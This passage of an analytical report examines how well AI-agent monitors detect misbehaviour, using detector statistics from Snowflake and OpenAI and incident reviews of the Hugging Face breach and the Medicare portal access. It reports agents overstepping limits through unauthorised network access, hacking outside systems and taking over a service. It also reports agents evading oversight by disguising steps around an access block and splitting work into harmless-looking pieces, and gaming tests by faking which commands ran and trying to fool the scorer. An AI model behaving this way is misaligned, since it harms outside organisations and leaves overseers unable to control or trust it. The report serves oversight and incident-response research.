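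Estimating recall from random checks would take a lot of reviewing. Suppose the detector raised no alarm on 100,000 sessions, and reviewers read 300 of them and found nothing wrong. As many as 1,000 of the rest could still be bad, which would mean a recall of only 2%. To be 95% confident that the detector had missed no more than 21, reviewers would have to read over 13,000 sessions without finding a bad one. Planting known misbehaviour takes less work, but it measures recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought to plant.

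The figures also provide little evidence about agents that misbehave on their own. Snowflake designed this detector to find people using agents for cyberattacks, and it warns against treating it as a general detector of misaligned agents. The 21 confirmed cases included some in which the agent went beyond what it was asked to do, but Snowflake doesn't report how many. Some of the 21 were attempts that other controls had blocked. Snowflake produced all the figures itself and plans to offer the detector to customers, but it did publish an unflattering result and says that the figures do not represent accuracy in production.

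A separate account from Snowflake describes a two-stage detector for user misuse and agents that overreach. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's security, the detector found risky activity by every participant but issued no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. This is good evidence that context removes false alarms. The trial would be more reassuring if a tester had deliberately exceeded that scope to check that the detector still raised an alert.

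Another trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One alarm was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network mapping. Three alarms are far too few to estimate precision, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

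Three language models also reviewed every trajectory in the evaluation, including those the detector had not flagged, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but Snowflake doesn't say how many the review found, and people would not examine cases where all three models made the same mistake.

The detector now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36, which a small team could review. At the precision found in the review of 610 sessions, the team would confirm about one flag a day, but that review may have covered a different version of the detector.

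### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alarms from tens of millions of trajectories over five months, but not the alarms' precision. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) doesn't report how many alerts the reviewers confirmed either.

The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read each session within 30 minutes of its end. It had the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious sessions to people.

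One alert concerned an agent that tried several ways around an "access is denied" error, disguising suspicious content and splitting the work into steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI investigated and found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour, which a reviewer judging only the agent would have missed. After OpenAI rewrote the instructions, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

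No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. How reassuring this is depends on the monitor's recall for such behaviour, *R*. If severe cases occur at random and the expected number over the five months is λ, the chance that the monitor flags none of them is

e^(−λR)

The probability of seeing zero alerts stays above 5% as long as λ, the expected number of severe cases, is below 3/*R*, where *R* is the recall. Zero alerts would therefore be compatible with about 3 severe cases at 90% recall and 30 at 10% recall. The tens of millions of trajectories don't affect this calculation. Severe cases would be a small share of all runs, but some could still have occurred.

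OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with any confidence how often the monitor missed cases in real, open-ended work. The monitor had a perfect score in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real deployment in several ways. The monitor also caught every case that employees reported, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases. If there were 5, the monitor's recall on such cases could still be as low as 55%. If there were 50, it would be above 94%.

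A small share of the traffic, less than 0.1%, was also unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local set-ups. If the total was 20 million trajectories, that could be up to 20,000 runs, or 20 for every moderate alert. These runs may not be typical, because an agent in a custom set-up may have unusual permissions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The attack came almost four months after OpenAI's account of its coding monitor. OpenAI says that until the attack, its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding and not on research. The attack therefore shows what happened in a part of the company with less monitoring, and is not evidence about how well the monitor worked on coding agents.

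OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
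| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the test |
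| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved | They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation |

OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July. By then, Hugging Face had already found the break-in itself.

The alerts on 27 June and 5 July were both correct. In June, responders learned that the agents were using a message board, which should have been alarming because the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. But the on-call staff judged that the run could continue. In July, responders treated the problem as compromised software and repaired it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet realised how important the agents' communication was.

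Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It's hard to judge the June decision without knowing how many similar alerts the staff had correctly dismissed that month. Still, communication between isolated agents breaks a rule and isn't just unusual, so pausing the run would have been reasonable even if most alerts were false.

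Stopping that run would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents responsible came from runs that began on or after 7 July. The responders would also have had to find out why the agents were communicating and whether other runs were affected. Attaching earlier alerts about the same test or service to each new alert would have helped, because the responders on 5 July could then have seen the observations from May and June alongside their own.

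On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. During that delay, at 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Under the new targets, staff would have been notified by 12:33 and would have paused the test by 13:03 unless they could show that the alarm was false.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that a separate reviewing model, which checks risky tool calls before an agent makes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and catching a known attack is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a new one. OpenAI doesn't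 give a false-alarm rate for either claim.

### Reading the evidence afterwards

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the earlier alerts, so the only account of who noticed what before the attack comes from OpenAI.

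The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to experiments. A routine alarm will cost far less to investigate, but an alarm about a group of agents can involve reviewing hundreds of transcripts.

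In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but the two statements may refer to different records. A reviewer should therefore check the transcript against the gateway or host log before reaching a verdict.

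The investigation also suggests that reviewers should ask early whether the agent's task was possible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents were mainly looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. An operator can't easily prove that a task is impossible, but a task that every previous run has failed deserves closer monitoring.

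The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in its own investigation, but the models' safety filters interfered. An operator who expects to use a language model for this work should first test it on records of an old attack.

Investigators need more than logs to fully explain an alarm. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to rerun the models in similar situations. Rerunning a model would help distinguish a one-off accident from behaviour it would repeat.

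### The Medicare portal

The Australian case went unnoticed for much longer. An OpenAI research model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that this happened during training and that, according to the Australian government, OpenAI became aware of it in August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

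The agency therefore learned of the access 84 days after it happened, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. The notice went to a general email inbox, and the agency later passed it to the national cybersecurity centre.

The Australian government had not noticed the access either. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The harm seems to have been limited, though nobody could have known that in June. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and officials described the portal's contents as aggregated statistics.

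This case also came after the March account and, like the Hugging Face attack, involved research work rather than internal coding. It shows why an operator needs to decide in advance who will contact an affected organisation, and how. A government agency can preserve its logs and check for other damage only after somebody tells it to look, and some logs may be gone after 84 days.

OpenAI has since begun searching its old records for other incidents. The Indian Express reports that the review uses AI to search 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. If it published how many confirmed incidents had triggered an alarm at the time, outsiders could make a first estimate of how much its monitoring had missed.
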